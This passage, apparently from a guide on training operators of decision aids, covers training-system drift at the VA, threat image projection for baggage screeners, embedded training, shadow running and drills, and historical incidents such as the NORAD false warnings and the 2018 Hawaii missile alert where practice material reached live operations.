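A training copy is accurate on the day someone makes it. As people change the live system, the copy gradually stops matching it, which is called drift.

In Spokane, the supplier, Cerner, completed the training copy in May 2020, five months before go-live, and the copy did not include later changes to the record system. By October, the live system had procedures and user roles that nobody had been able to practise. VA OIG concluded that these gaps, together with the lack of practice outside class, had made people less able to use the system. The VA manager responsible for the training disagreed and said that the copy was very similar to the live system and that losing contact with the hospital for five months during the pandemic had mattered more. But the manager acknowledged that the copy lacked the functions for managing referrals, which was the biggest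 gap in the training.

According to the congressional watchdog GAO, the VA stopped introducing the system at more hospitals in 2023, after veterans and clinicians reported that it was not meeting expectations. MDedge's *VA Restarts EHR Rollout After Addressing Issues* reports that four Michigan hospitals began using it on April 11, 2026. The VA says it has fixed hundreds of problems. Healthcare Dive reported that the department had still not carried out 16 of GAO's 18 recommendations, some of which concerned training.

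To detect drift, an employer can start by listing the software version, settings and user roles of both systems and comparing the lists after every change. The lists will miss any change that nobody recorded, so the employer should also run the same test cases through both systems and compare the results. If an update alters the aid's answer in 1% of cases, a set of 100 test cases has a 63% chance of including at least one of them, and a set of 300 has a 95% chance. Some aids, including many language models, can answer the same case differently each time. The employer then has to run every case several times and check whether answers differ more between the two systems than between runs of the same system.

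An experienced operator should also do a normal hour's work in the copy, from the first screen to the last. This would probably have revealed the missing referrals in Spokane, which comparing the aid's answers alone would not have done. Practice cases can also become outdated, even if the copy's software matches the live system's, because passengers start carrying new devices or a hospital begins treating different patients.

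The best times for these checks are just before the course, when the team can still correct the copy, and just before go-live. If the second check finds a difference, operators need to practise whatever has changed. The VA relied partly on written guides to cover functions missing from its copy, but reading them was optional, and the VA couldn't check whether anyone had read them.

### From a practice record to real patients

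Stephenson and colleagues gave 116 doctors in training ten minutes with the record of one of their two invented patients. An instructor then immediately showed each doctor which problems they had missed and where to find them in the record. Twenty-five of the doctors later worked on the other patient, most of them after more than a month. These 25 had found about 40% of the 14 problems (between five and six) the first time, and they found about 63% (roughly nine) the second time.

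Growing experience probably does not explain the whole improvement, because even the most senior doctors found only 49% on their first attempt. But the researchers had no comparison group that returned without having done the exercise, and they did not measure whether the doctors made fewer mistakes with real patients.

Other researchers came closer to measuring live work by using a hospital's computer logs. Fifty-seven trainee paediatricians had attended a one-hour simulated-patient exercise that introduced two tools, one for graphing a patient's data and one for finding information. After the exercise, they used the graphing tool in 73% of their working weeks, compared with 47% for weeks before the exercise and for colleagues who never attended. For the information tool, the figures were 85% and 36%. Use of neither tool declined over a typical follow-up of 19 weeks.

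This is better evidence that practice carries over, because the logs recorded what doctors did with real patients when no instructor was watching. Keener trainees may have been more likely to attend, although the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for experience. The logs also don't record whether the doctors made better decisions with what they found.

A small randomised trial looked at both skills, though only in simulation. Malin, Centers and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Electronic Medical Record Training on Pediatric Residents’ Learning Outcomes*, put 28 new doctors through two emergency scenarios, one involving a child with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. All then discussed the sepsis case with an instructor, but only half also learned how to find and graph the relevant data in the electronic record. All 28 repeated both scenarios three to six months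 later.

| Average gain in score | With record training | Discussion only |
|---|---|---|
| Using the record, sepsis case | 2.9 | 0.8 |
| Using the record, breathing case | 3.0 | 0.3 |
| Treating the patient, sepsis case | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| Treating the patient, breathing case | 0.8 | 0.5 |

The trained doctors used the record better even in the breathing emergency, which no instructor had discussed with them. The differences in treatment were small enough to have been due to chance. With only 14 doctors in each group, the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The lead researcher scored how the doctors used the record and knew which of them had received the training.

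On this evidence, a training copy can teach people to find information, and the habit can last for months in live work. It is much less certain that they then make better decisions. An employer should therefore test operators' decisions separately from their use of the screens, including whether they reject the aid's wrong advice. There is also little research on this kind of training. *The electronic health record as a teaching and learning tool*, a review of work with trainee doctors, found only four studies that used simulated records for teaching.

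### What a simulator can restore

Training away from live work removes much of what makes the job difficult, but a simulator can restore the workload fairly easily. An instructor can add a queue, a ringing telephone or a second alarm, and measure whether trainees still check the aid when they are busy, which is when complacency tends to set in. Trainees should learn to check the aid before the instructor adds this pressure, or they may practise checking it badly.

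Rare threats are harder to reproduce. If one bag in 1,000 contained a threat and each bag took eight seconds, a trainee would have to screen bags for more than two hours, on average, to see one. Courses therefore add extra threats, but trainees then practise expecting to find something. A few long sessions with almost no threats could show an instructor whose attention drifts, but reproducing months of uneventful work would cost too much.

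No simulator can reproduce the real consequences of a mistake. A trainee who clears a bomb only sees a message on a screen, and nobody misses a flight if the trainee holds too many bags. Operators may therefore be bolder about overriding the aid in training than at work, where doing so might annoy a supervisor. An instructor can score delays as well as missed threats, which at least makes trainees weigh one against the other.

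A course also takes trainees away from their colleagues' habits, which can be an advantage. Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *Using EHR Simulations to Improve Pediatric Residents' Efficiency* says that what trainee doctors learn from their supervisors is often outdated and leaves out newer, better tools. But trainees return to those supervisors after the course and may soon copy them again. A simulator can help if the whole team trains together, though the VA manager admitted that this had not happened in Spokane. The instructor can also play a colleague who urges the trainee to accept the aid's advice and move on. To make this realistic, someone first has to watch how people behave in live work.

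Nuclear power stations make particularly thorough use of simulators because operators can't practise emergencies on a working reactor. World Nuclear News' *Control room simulator launched for lead-cooled BREST-OD-300 reactor* (2026) describes a full-scale replica of the control room for a new type of Russian reactor, where staff can train before the reactor starts up. World Nuclear News' *Xudabao control room simulator commissioned* (2026) reports that a simulator for two Chinese reactors began operating in August. Halldale's *Advanced Reactor Site Gets Operator Training Simulator* reports that in November the manufacturer Curtiss-Wright finished installing one at the site of TerraPower's Natrium reactor in Wyoming.

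Training before a plant starts up interrupts no live work. However, a simulator for the first reactor of its kind has to rely on engineers' calculations, because no such plant has ever run. Engineers will need to compare the simulator with the real reactor once it is operating, and staff may have to relearn whatever the calculations got wrong. An employer introducing a decision aid at an existing workplace is in a better position because it can record real cases and working conditions before it builds the simulator.

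Writing the exercises may soon take less time. Halldale's *AI Comes to Nuclear Plant Operator Simulators* reports an October 2026 agreement between the simulator maker GSE Solutions and the AI company Nuclearn. They plan to offer software that would produce an exercise from an instructor's description in ordinary language, summarise how trainees performed and adapt quizzes to their results. The companies have announced only a plan, so nobody yet knows whether operators will learn as much from these exercises as from those written by people. Experienced operators should try each one first, as they would with an exercise written by a person.

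## Training on the live system while work continues

A simulator or a course takes operators away from their posts. Five other methods let them practise where they work, and each one interrupts live work differently:

| Method | What the operator does | Staff | Equipment | Real decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat image projection | Screens real bags, some of them with a fictional threat added to the image | Stay at their posts | Stays in service | Mixed with training material all day |
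| Embedded training | Does an exercise on the real equipment in a training mode | Need cover during the exercise | The trainee's console is unavailable | Safe as long as the training mode keeps them separate |
| Shadow running | Decides real cases as before and sees the aid's output afterwards | Need time for the comparison | Stays in service | Safe as long as the output stays hidden until the decision is final |
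| Drill in the real workplace | Responds with colleagues to an invented event | Often the whole team on duty | Often part of the room | At risk if anyone takes the drill for a real event, or the reverse |
| Supervised live work | Uses the aid on real cases while a colleague checks | A colleague's time | Stays in service | No invented cases, but the trainee's mistakes are real |

### How threat image projection works

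Threat image projection makes up for the rarity of real bombs by adding fictional threats to the images that screeners judge at work. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*, and Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, describe the process. For a cabin bag, it goes roughly like this:

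1. The software chooses a bag. If the rate is one in 50, it varies the gap so that the screener can't predict the next insertion.
2. It picks a threat at random from a library of X-ray images of guns, knives, bombs and other dangerous objects.
3. It chooses a position in the image of the real bag and merges the two pictures, adjusting the threat's colour and brightness for its material and for anything that overlaps it.
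4. The screener sees what looks like an ordinary bag and has a set time in which to report a threat.
5. A message tells the screener that the threat was fictional and whether the screener caught it. If the screener reports a threat when the software has not inserted one, a message says that too, and the screener has to treat the bag as suspect.

The screener still has to decide about the real bag, so they must look at it again without the fictional threat. The message appears before anyone stops the passenger, which protects live work.

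Checked baggage allows a simpler method. The screeners often work out of sight of the passengers, so the software can show them an image of an entire fictional bag. At a checkpoint, the screener can see the belt and would notice that the bag in the image wasn't on it. The software can also show harmless fictional bags to measure how often a screener raises a false alarm.

Projection gives screeners practice at recognising threats, but an aid that marks explosives also requires them to judge the marks. If the software adds a fictional bomb after the aid has analysed the bag, the bomb will have no mark, and screeners will practise only on the aid's misses. If every fictional bomb has a mark, they will practise only on correct alarms and may come to depend on the marks. An employer should ask the supplier which of these happens, and preferably have the software insert both marked and unmarked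 bombs.

Fictional threats delay screening only slightly. Suppose a screener judges 200 images an hour, one in 50 contains a fictional threat, and each of these takes 15 extra seconds. The screener would see four fictional threats an hour and lose one minute. Over ten hours a week at the screen, that is 40 threats for ten minutes of delay, and nobody would have to cover the post. In ten minutes on X-Ray Tutor, the same screener would see 75 to 150 images, so a course is a much faster way to learn.

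### The plan for the CTX 5000

In 1996, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set out to test projection on a decision aid called the CTX 5000. The machine scanned checked bags for explosives and cleared those in which it found nothing suspicious. When it raised an alarm, the operator saw the suspect area outlined on the image, with its density and mass, and decided whether to clear the bag.

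Operators sometimes cleared bags that contained explosives. The National Academies' *Bulk Explosives Detection* describes airport tests of the machine from the same period. Because the required detection rate is secret, the report gives results as percentages of that rate. In a San Francisco test with 131 samples, the machine alone reached 102% of the required rate, but the machine and operator together reached only 89%, so the operators had cleared about one in eight of the explosives that the machine had found. They had also removed nearly all of its false alarms, which fell from 150% of the permitted rate to 5%.

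Cormier and Fobes (1996), in *Test and Evaluation Plan for Threat Image Projection with the CTX 5000*, paired an offline computer-based course with online projection. The course would teach the skill quickly through concentrated practice. Projection would then spread further practice over normal working days, which earlier research had found better for remembering a skill. After the course, each new operator would follow this schedule:

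| Period | What the operator would do |
|---|---|
| Days 1–2 | Screen real bags for at least eight hours without projection |
| Day 3 | Take an offline test with 15 true and 15 false alarms |
| Days 4–14 | Screen real bags with about five fictional threats a day |
| Day 15 | Take a second offline test with new images |
| The next two months | Screen real bags with about two fictional threats a day |

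Four experienced operators in San Francisco would try the procedure first, seeing one fictional bag for every 75 real ones. About four in five of the fictional bags would contain a bomb, and the rest would be false alarms. The researchers also planned to check whether operators still recognised a fictional bag three weeks later, because the small library would have to repeat images.

The plan set sensible conditions for success, and an employer could use all of them. Operators should not take longer over alarms with projection than without it, and bags should not pile up. If operators rejected fictional false alarms more often than real ones, something in the pictures probably revealed that they were fictional.

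However, the plan was a weak test of whether projection improves detection. It expected only 10 to 15 new operators. All of them would have projection, so if their scores rose between the two tests, nobody could tell whether the cause was projection or two weeks of experience with the machine. The minimum standard was only that scores should not fall.

The FAA scheduled a final report for May 1997 but does not appear to have published any results. In October 1999 it was still evaluating projection in the field, by then on the newer CTX 5500. Monichetti and Snyder (2000), in *Test and Evaluation Plan for the Laboratory Validation*, were still planning to validate the version for ordinary X-ray machines.

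### Operators who changed the settings

By 1999, the FAA had told airlines to turn projection on but had given them no further instructions. The U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Report on the Follow-up Audit of Deployment of Explosives Detection Equipment* (1999) found that, at seven large airports, some airlines and screening companies ran projection as they saw fit and others ignored it.

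Operators at two airports had learned passwords meant for supervisors. At one of them, operators had turned projection off several times or changed its timing. Once, they set it to insert a fictional bag after every three bags, so they would have known when the next one was coming. The auditors reported the problem, but when they returned, the password had not changed and projection was off on one machine.

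Some official settings were also poor. The FAA said the usual rate was one fictional bag per 100, but the auditors found a busy machine set to one in eight, give or take two. At 200 images an hour and 15 seconds per fictional bag, that rate would take up more than six minutes of every hour. Operators could also easily learn to expect the next test.

The auditors recommended that the FAA not rely on any projection data until it had proper controls. Stefani (2000), in *Aviation Security*, told Congress that the FAA had since standardised the rate, tightened control of passwords and required projection in every session. An employer needs the same controls, and should also have someone outside the team compare the number of fictional threats shown each week with the number expected, because a shortfall would mean somebody had turned projection off.

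### Fictional threats that look wrong

Even with the right settings, projection works as intended only if screeners can't tell a fictional threat from a real one. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 professional screeners at a European airport rate 600 images from the airport's projection system. At least 12 screeners rated each image.

They judged that 34% of the images showed an artifact or an unrealistic scenario. Artifacts, found in 24% of images, are visible faults in the merging, such as a bomb that seems to pass through the heel of a shoe. Unrealistic scenarios, found in 26%, show something no attacker would do, though the picture itself may be flawless. Screeners interviewed beforehand gave the example of a gun lying on top of a small purse.

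| Where the software put the threat | Artifact | Unrealistic scenario | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| In a bag | 7% | 3% | 8% |
| Among loose items in a tray | 45% | 56% | 65% |

Most of the problem therefore comes from trays, where there is little to hide a threat behind. If an airport stopped projecting threats into trays, screeners would soon notice and might relax whenever a tray came through. Adding threats that could plausibly lie in a tray, such as a bomb built into a laptop, seems better.

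Riz à Porta and colleagues conclude that projection still serves its purpose, since screeners found two-thirds of the images realistic. That is reasonable, but the screeners rated the images at leisure, after an hour's introduction to artifacts. The study didn't measure whether screeners use artifacts to catch fictional threats at work. If they do, they may be practising how to spot artifacts, and the airport will overestimate how many real threats they would find. The images also came from one airport's conventional machines, so another airport should have its own screeners rate a sample.

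### Retraining screeners with low hit rates

Projection also produces a hit rate, the share of fictional threats that a screener catches. At many European airports, under EU rules, a screener whose hit rate falls below a minimum must take remedial training and pass an image test before returning to work. Screeners stay at their posts during projection, but under these rules a low hit rate can take them off live work, so the rate needs to be reliable.

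Hofer and Schwaninger tested whether hit rates measure a stable skill, using data from 333 cabin-baggage screeners. They compared each screener's hit rates on even and odd days. If the skill were stable, screeners who did well on even days should also have done well on odd days. The correlation, which would be 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none, was only 0.19 for one month of data and 0.33 for seven months.

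For 74 screeners of checked baggage, the correlation was 0.70 after one month and above 0.9 after six. They all saw the same images of complete fictional bags, chosen to cover a wide range of difficulty. The cabin screeners saw easier threats, which nearly all of them caught, and the software added these at random to the bags being screened. The correlation for cabin screeners may have been low partly because they were about equally good.

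A screener's hit rate depends partly on which images they happen to receive. In *The Impact of Image Based Factors and Training on Threat Detection Performance*, Schwaninger, Bolfing and colleagues analysed 16,329 insertions seen by about 700 screeners. The hit rate depended most on how hard the threat was to recognise, partly because of its angle, and then on how much other objects covered it. A screener who receives several awkward angles in a month will look worse than an equally skilled colleague.

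Competent screeners can score below the minimum by chance and be sent for retraining. Suppose every screener catches 88% of fictional bombs, which was the average hit rate for all threats at the airport that Riz à Porta and colleagues studied. If each screener sees 40 fictional bombs a month and the minimum is 80%, about 4% of screeners would fall below it in any month, or 22 in a workforce of 500. If the airport scored each screener on 200 bombs, collected over five months, fewer than one in 1,000 would fall below the minimum. But the airport would then take five months to notice a screener who really is poor, so a low monthly score should probably lead first to an offline test in which everyone sees the same images.

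A screener can also get a high hit rate by reporting many bags as suspicious. Individual cabin screeners reported between 0% and 19% of the bags that contained no fictional threat. Hofer and Schwaninger therefore recommend measuring false alarms as well, which is easy with fictional bags in checked baggage but harder at a checkpoint.

None of these studies compared screeners who had projection with similar screeners who did not. The case for projection rests on the well-supported finding that people miss rare targets, and on the feedback it gives screeners, who otherwise rarely get any.

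### Embedded training

Embedded training runs an exercise on the operational equipment. *Development of Embedded Live, Virtual, and Constructive Training* (Harrison and Rhinesmith, 2011) gives the US Army's definition of it as a capability "hosted in hardware and/or software, integrated into the overall equipment configuration". The capability supports training, assessment and exercise control on that equipment, with additional devices and data where necessary. The operator uses the normal screens and controls, but a simulation supplies some or all of what the screens show.

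A "safe mode" protects live work during training. When a military vehicle is in this mode, its controls seem to respond, but it can't move or fire its weapons, and invented data can't reach the map that commanders use for real operations. Harrison and Rhinesmith add that the crew must be able to return to real work immediately without losing anything.

In *Benefits and Techniques of Integrating Embedded Training Capabilities*, Nguyen, Davidson and colleagues (2005) explain how they built a training mode into the console that controls the electricity supply on a US Navy destroyer. An instructor connects a laptop and requests training mode. The console checks that the change is safe, for instance by confirming that the switchboard is under local control, then flashes a button for the operator to press. Relays then disconnect the console's switches and dials from the ship's generators and connect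 them to a simulation on the laptop.

The instructor might simulate a fire in one generator. The operator should open its circuit breaker, release the extinguishing gas and start the standby generator. Meanwhile, the instructor's laptop receives readings from the real generators, so the instructor can abort the exercise if one develops a fault.

The ship keeps its electricity, but the console can't control the supply during the exercise, so sailors presumably have to control it at the equipment. In another mode, the trainee keeps control of the real generators while the instructor falsifies individual signals. This keeps the console in service but is riskier, because a trainee who believes a false fire alarm could shut down a generator the ship needs. The system had passed its first tests when Nguyen and colleagues described it, but no ship had used it.

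Training on the live system also requires instructors. Aegis, the US Navy's air-defence system, can run a simulated mission on a ship's own computers while the crew respond at their usual workstations. *The Advanced Embedded Training System (AETS)* (Zachary, Cannon-Bowers and colleagues, 1999) reports that this took nearly one instructor for each trainee. The instructors were more experienced members of the crew, so an exercise could take nearly twice as many people from their normal duties as there were trainees.

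Zachary and colleagues built software to let one instructor handle four trainees. It worked out which actions each trainee should take, such as warning an approaching aircraft, and recorded whether the trainee took them. It left detailed feedback until the end because stopping one operator would have stopped the whole team. In 1998, a team of four tried a laboratory version in four exercises, and Navy instructors and operators liked it. The researchers did not measure whether it improved anyone's performance.

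The Army has wanted embedded training for decades but has found it hard to get. It terminated Future Combat Systems, the first programme to require fully integrated embedded training. *Army Moving Toward ‘Embedded Training’ to Blend Live, Simulated Exercises* (Magnuson, 2026) reports that the Army engineer Amit Kapadia told a conference in April 2026 that commanders want simulators inside cockpits and ground vehicles. His office was creating the post of chief engineer for embedded training. Kapadia said that embedding training in a new assault helicopter, for example, would require digital models of the aircraft's electronics, and that his office was still working out how to do this.

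An employer who wants a training mode should ask for it before buying the aid. Adding one to the destroyer's console required new relays, circuit cards and a simulation with about 40,000 lines of code. A software aid on an ordinary computer should be far easier to adapt, but the supplier still has to keep exercise data out of real records.

Embedded training is much less disruptive when the equipment stands idle for part of the day. In 2000, Stefani reported that more than half of the CTX machines at US airports were screening fewer than 225 bags a day, although each could handle 225 an hour. Their operators had plenty of time for exercises and probably needed them, because they saw so few real alarms.

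### Shadow running

In shadow running, the aid analyses real cases but its output has no effect on decisions. Employers usually do this to test the aid. For example, a radiologist reads mammograms as before while the aid's marks go into a file that the radiologist can't see. The radiologist can work without interruption but learns nothing from the shadow run.

Shadow running becomes training only if operators later see the aid's output beside their own decisions. A radiologist, for example, records a decision, which the system locks. Some days later, they reopen the case and see their decision, the aid's marks and the right answer, if it is known by then. The comparison shows where the aid would have helped or misled them. Seeing the marks before deciding could influence a real diagnosis, and nobody would know what the radiologist would have decided alone.

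The comparison takes time, so somebody has to choose which cases to review. Over ten shifts of 200 cases, the aid in the earlier worked example would raise 117 alarms, 18 of them genuine, and miss two threats. At a minute each, an operator could review the 18 genuine alarms, both misses and 20 of the false alarms in 40 minutes. The instructor should also give the operator the full totals, because nearly half of the alarms in this selection are genuine, compared with 15% in live work.

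The employer has to decide in advance what to do when the aid finds something serious that the operator missed. Leaving a possible cancer in a file until a training session would be indefensible. Another doctor could check such cases while there is still time to act, but the aid would then be affecting patients' care, and the employer would need to treat it as in use.

Shadow running also shows how often the aid errs on the employer's own cases, which may differ from the supplier's, and records how well operators work without the aid. But operators never have to resist wrong advice while making a decision, so they still need practice with the aid's failures.

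### Drills in the real workplace

In a drill in the real workplace, which hospitals call in situ simulation, a team responds to an invented event at its normal posts. In an emergency department, the patient might be a mannequin whose invented test results lead the aid to suggest the wrong diagnosis. Team members have to find the evidence against the diagnosis on their own screens and persuade each other that the aid is wrong. Threat image projection can't teach this, because a message ends the exercise before the screener has to call a supervisor or hold a passenger.

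Drills on live equipment have limited realism when the equipment has no training mode. Before the destroyer console had one, instructors ran drills while the console was controlling the real generators. They sometimes stuck a paper picture of a reading over the dial, and often had to stop the trainee from taking the correct action. A wrong action could have injured someone or damaged the equipment.

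Drills can also be run without telling the operators. The FAA's airport tests of the CTX included a blind test with improvised explosive devices, and operators again lowered the detection rate below what the machine achieved alone. Such a test shows how operators behave when they don't know they are being tested, but it is a poor first lesson, and the organiser needs someone on hand who can stop the response before it disrupts the airport.

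The right to cancel an announced drill is the main protection for live work. Just before the drill, someone who is not taking part should decide whether the department can spare the people and the room. That person should also be able to stop the drill if a real emergency arrives. Everyone needs to know the phrase that stops it, and labels should distinguish practice drugs and records from real ones.

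Cancellations mean some operators miss their training. Suppose an employer schedules two drills for each of its 50 operators and has to cancel 30% of the drills. If cancellations fall at random, four or five operators will miss both. In practice, cancellations fall on the busiest shifts, so the people who most need to practise under pressure are the most likely to miss training. An employer should record the cancellation rate for each shift and keep a list of who has taken part. If the rate is high, the drills are interrupting live work more than the department can tolerate, and a simulator may be better.

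### Supervised live work

In supervised live work, a new user handles real cases with the aid while a supervising colleague checks the decisions before they take effect. Because the cases are real, there is no invented material to keep separate. The protection depends on the quality of the check, however, and supervisors have to train first because they may know no more about a new aid than the trainee does.

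A second person doesn't necessarily catch the aid's mistakes, as Skitka's crew experiment showed. A supervisor who sees the aid's advice may accept it for the same reasons the trainee does. It would be safer for the supervisor to judge at least a sample of cases before seeing the aid's advice.

The trainee should also record a decision before the supervisor speaks. Cormier and Fobes noted that CTX operators sometimes resolved an alarm with a supervisor, or were overruled, so the records could not show what the operator would have done alone. They planned offline tests partly for this reason.

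Checking every case would double the staff needed. With the aid in the worked example, a supervisor could instead check all the alarms, about 12 in a shift of 200 cases, and one in ten of the other cases, for a total of about 31. But this would catch only about one in ten of the threats that both the aid and the trainee had missed. For threats as serious as bombs, the supervisor should check every case at first.

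Supervised work also provides little practice with the aid's mistakes, because a trainee could easily finish a supervised week without meeting a miss.

### Which methods suit someone new to the aid

Embedded training suits beginners best because the instructor can choose the cases, stop to explain and simulate failures of the aid, and mistakes harm nobody. It can take place before go-live if the equipment arrives early enough. Shadow running also works before go-live, but only for people who already know the job, because they have to decide real cases without the aid.

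Supervised live work is a good last step for someone who has already practised with the aid's failures, because a trainee who hasn't will first meet them on real cases. Drills are also for people who can already use the aid, since they teach a team to use it together and a beginner will probably spend the time trying to find the right screen.

Threat image projection mainly maintains skill. It requires a screener who is already judging real bags, and its messages show whether a threat was present but not how to recognise the next one. Cormier and Fobes therefore put the course and at least eight hours of ordinary screening before the first fictional bag. Before go-live, threat image projection can run only on the old machine, where screeners keep up their skill at reading images but learn nothing about the new aid's mistakes.

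The methods that disrupt work least are therefore mostly the least suitable for beginners. If an employer relies on projection and a supervisor because nobody can be spared for a course, operators learn to use the aid while responsible for real passengers or patients. Shadow running is the main exception, and in the example above it requires less than an hour of review from each experienced operator for every ten shifts.

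## When training material reaches live work by mistake

Embedded training and workplace drills put invented events on, or close to, the equipment that handles real ones. Sometimes invented events get mixed in with real ones, and investigators have examined a few such cases closely enough to identify the missing barrier. These cases don't establish how often barriers fail, because an employer who catches a misplaced practice record within minutes has little reason to publish a report about it.

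### The false missile warning of 9 November 1979

The North American Air Defense Command (NORAD), which the United States and Canada run together, watches for missile attacks. In 1979, its computers in Cheyenne Mountain, Colorado, combined satellite and radar data into a warning display, and officers judged whether warnings were genuine. On 9 November, the display showed a mass attack that was not happening.

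Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained the incident to President Carter in a secret report that has since been declassified. The White House aide Odom (1979) forwarded the report with a covering note in *NORAD False Alarm*. The officers on duty could not tell at first that the warning was false, because it looked real on the display. The same warning appeared at the headquarters of the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled American nuclear bombers and land-based missiles, and at the Pentagon's command centre.

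SAC and the Pentagon also received data straight from the sensors, and within a minute their officers had noticed discrepancies. The satellites and radars were working normally, but the satellites showed no launches and the radars had detected no missiles from submarines, although NORAD's display showed more than 200. Less than six minutes after the first alarm, an emergency conference of officers concluded that the attack was false. The Air Force Historical Foundation gives slightly different times, with three minutes of test data and eight minutes before NORAD declared that no attack was under way.

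By then, ten fighters had taken off, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents. The aircraft from which the president would command a nuclear war had also taken off, without him. Brown told Carter that no nuclear forces had gone on higher alert, but the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* (2015) says missile crews were on their highest alert and bomber crews were boarding their planes. Brown had an obvious interest in reassuring the president, but later accounts may have mixed up two incidents. For example, the National Security Archive dates a famous night-time call to Carter's national security adviser to November 1979, while Kimball (2019) links it to another false alarm in June 1980.

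Sources also disagree about what entered the system. Newspapers reported at the time that someone had loaded a training tape by mistake, and UPI (2019) still described the cause as a missile launch drill. The National Security Archive calls the wrong-tape story a distortion and says that software simulating an attack was testing the computers when its output somehow reached the live display. Official accounts likewise refer to a test scenario. For instance, *Telegram From the Department of State to the U.S. Mission* (1979) informed NATO allies that part of a recorded test scenario had gone outside NORAD headquarters in error.

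How it got there is still unknown. After four months of investigation, NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), wrote that the exact failure "could not be replicated" and that the cause might have been human error, computer error or both.

Engineers could connect a test computer to the live system because the two were not kept separate. NORAD had earlier asked for an isolated computer for testing but did not get the money. After the incident, it banned anyone from connecting the test computer without coordinating with and warning everyone concerned. Brown assured Carter that this eliminated the possibility of a recurrence, but that was too confident because people could still break the ban.

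GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) describes the lasting remedy, a separate test centre away from the mountain. The centre cost $16 million and duplicated the functions of the live computers, so engineers could test software without touching the live system. This remedy works even when nobody can explain the failure, because the false attack stays on the test centre's screens whether a person loads the wrong tape or a program sends its output to the wrong place.

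### The false warnings of 1980

Before the test centre was ready, simulated data reached NORAD as real on two consecutive days. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) contains the Pentagon's internal memos about both. On 5 March, engineers were testing a west coast radar that was not yet in service. Two simulations ran correctly, but in the third the radar's computer matched a simulated target to a real one and reported it to NORAD. Officers recognised the mistake immediately.

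NORAD's computers could have rejected the simulated target if it had carried a label that the software could not remove. A duplicate of those computers would not have prevented the error, which arose in the radar itself.

The next day, during a test that included a satellite ground station in Australia, a switch in the wrong position sent test data out as real. The memos differ on whether the operator there made the mistake or received the wrong order. No forces reacted. Everyone involved had received 72 hours' notice, lights in the command post showed that a test was under way, and an open voice line connected the participants. These precautions let people recognize the test data at once, although they didn't stop it from going out.

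The false alarm of 3 June involved no training or test scenario, but it came from a similar weakness. NORAD continuously sent messages to other command posts to check that the lines were working. Hart and Goldwater's 1980 report to their Senate committee, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, states that these messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros in place of the number of missiles. A faulty circuit changed some zeros to twos. SAC sent its crews to their aircraft to start the engines. NORAD's staff could not see what their system was transmitting.

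On 6 June, NORAD ran the live system in the same configuration to find the fault. The error recurred, and the SAC crews started their engines again. NORAD later gave the line checks their own format and added a display of outgoing messages. An employer should also be wary of a practice alarm that differs from a real one in only one field.

### The Hawaii alert of 2018

On 13 January 2018, phones across Hawaii displayed a warning that a ballistic missile was approaching. A warning officer had mistaken a drill for a real attack and sent a real alert; no test data had leaked.

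*False Emergency Alert in Hawaii* (Wiley, 2018) presents early findings from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) investigation. At 8:05 a.m., just after a shift change, the night supervisor phoned the day shift, pretending to be the US military's Pacific command, and played a recording. It began and ended with "exercise, exercise, exercise", but it also included "this is not a drill", a sentence from the script for a real alert. The night supervisor had chosen the shift change because responding would be harder then, and gave the officers no notice. The day supervisor knew about the drill but thought it was for the departing shift, so nobody was supervising the officers who took the call.

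Three officers heard the recording over a speakerphone. The one at the alert terminal reported hearing "this is not a drill" but not the word "exercise". At 8:07, this officer picked the real alert from a menu that listed live and test messages together. The software displayed the same prompt it used for tests, "Are you sure that you want to send this Alert?", and the officer clicked yes.

The officer refused to speak to the investigators, so they relied on a written statement. The FCC's final report nevertheless concluded that the officer believed the threat was real, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *FCC's final report on false missile alert cites human error*.

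If that is right, clearer screens might not have helped. Wiley criticised the software for using the same interface and log-in for tests and live alerts, when other agencies separate them or use colours and watermarks. Those features help keep operators from accidentally sending a live alert instead of a test, but they do little to stop someone who means to send a live alert.

The agency did not require a second person to confirm the alert. The other officers knew that it was an exercise, so either of them would probably have stopped the alert if asked to confirm it. The Hawaii Department of Defense's *FAQs Related to the Ballistic Missile False Alert* (2018) lists a two-person rule for tests and real alerts among the agency's first changes. The rule would have been less useful if everyone in the room had missed the word "exercise". A call back to the Pacific command, which knew there was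 no missile, would have been a more independent check, but it would also delay a real warning.

The agency had not prepared for a false alert either. At 8:12, it cancelled further transmission, but this did not remove the message from phones or tell people they were safe. The first public correction came on social media at 8:20, 13 minutes after the alert, according to the FCC's *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency*. The governor could not repeat it until 8:24 because he didn't know his Twitter password. Staff then had to choose a type of message, check the choice with federal officials and write the correction. Phones received it at 8:45, 38 minutes after the alert. The agency now keeps a correction ready to send, and any employer whose drills could reach the public should write one before the first drill.

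### Training saline given to patients

Training material can also reach live work through a storeroom. Hospitals and colleges buy imitation drugs and fluids so that trainees can practise on mannequins. *Notes from the Field*, by Robyn, Hunter and colleagues, reports that American clinics gave patients a non-sterile practice version of saline, the salt solution that nurses drip into a vein.

The company Wallcur began shipping the product in May 2014. In December, New York health officials learned that two patients at an urgent care clinic had developed fevers during infusions and gone to hospital. Investigators then used the distributors' order records to find every clinic that had bought it.

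| What the investigation found | Number |
|---|---|
| Clinics that had bought the practice saline | 43, in 23 states |
| Clinics that might have given it to patients | 10, in 9 states |
| Patients who might have received it | 45 |
| People with reported adverse events | 25 |
| People who went to hospital | 11 |
| Deaths among patients who received it | 2, from causes that may be unrelated |

The 45 include people counted only because they were treated while the product was in the building, so some of them may have received ordinary saline. Other patients may have received the training product without anyone reporting it, and the national total is unknown.

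None of the clinics realised they were buying a practice product. They ordered from their usual medical distributors, and two clinics had seen a notice that their normal saline was unavailable and that they should choose an alternative. The bag closely resembled a real one. It was labelled "PRACTI-0.9% Sodium Chloride", the words identifying it as a simulation product were less than two millimetres high, and nothing on it warned against giving it to a patient.

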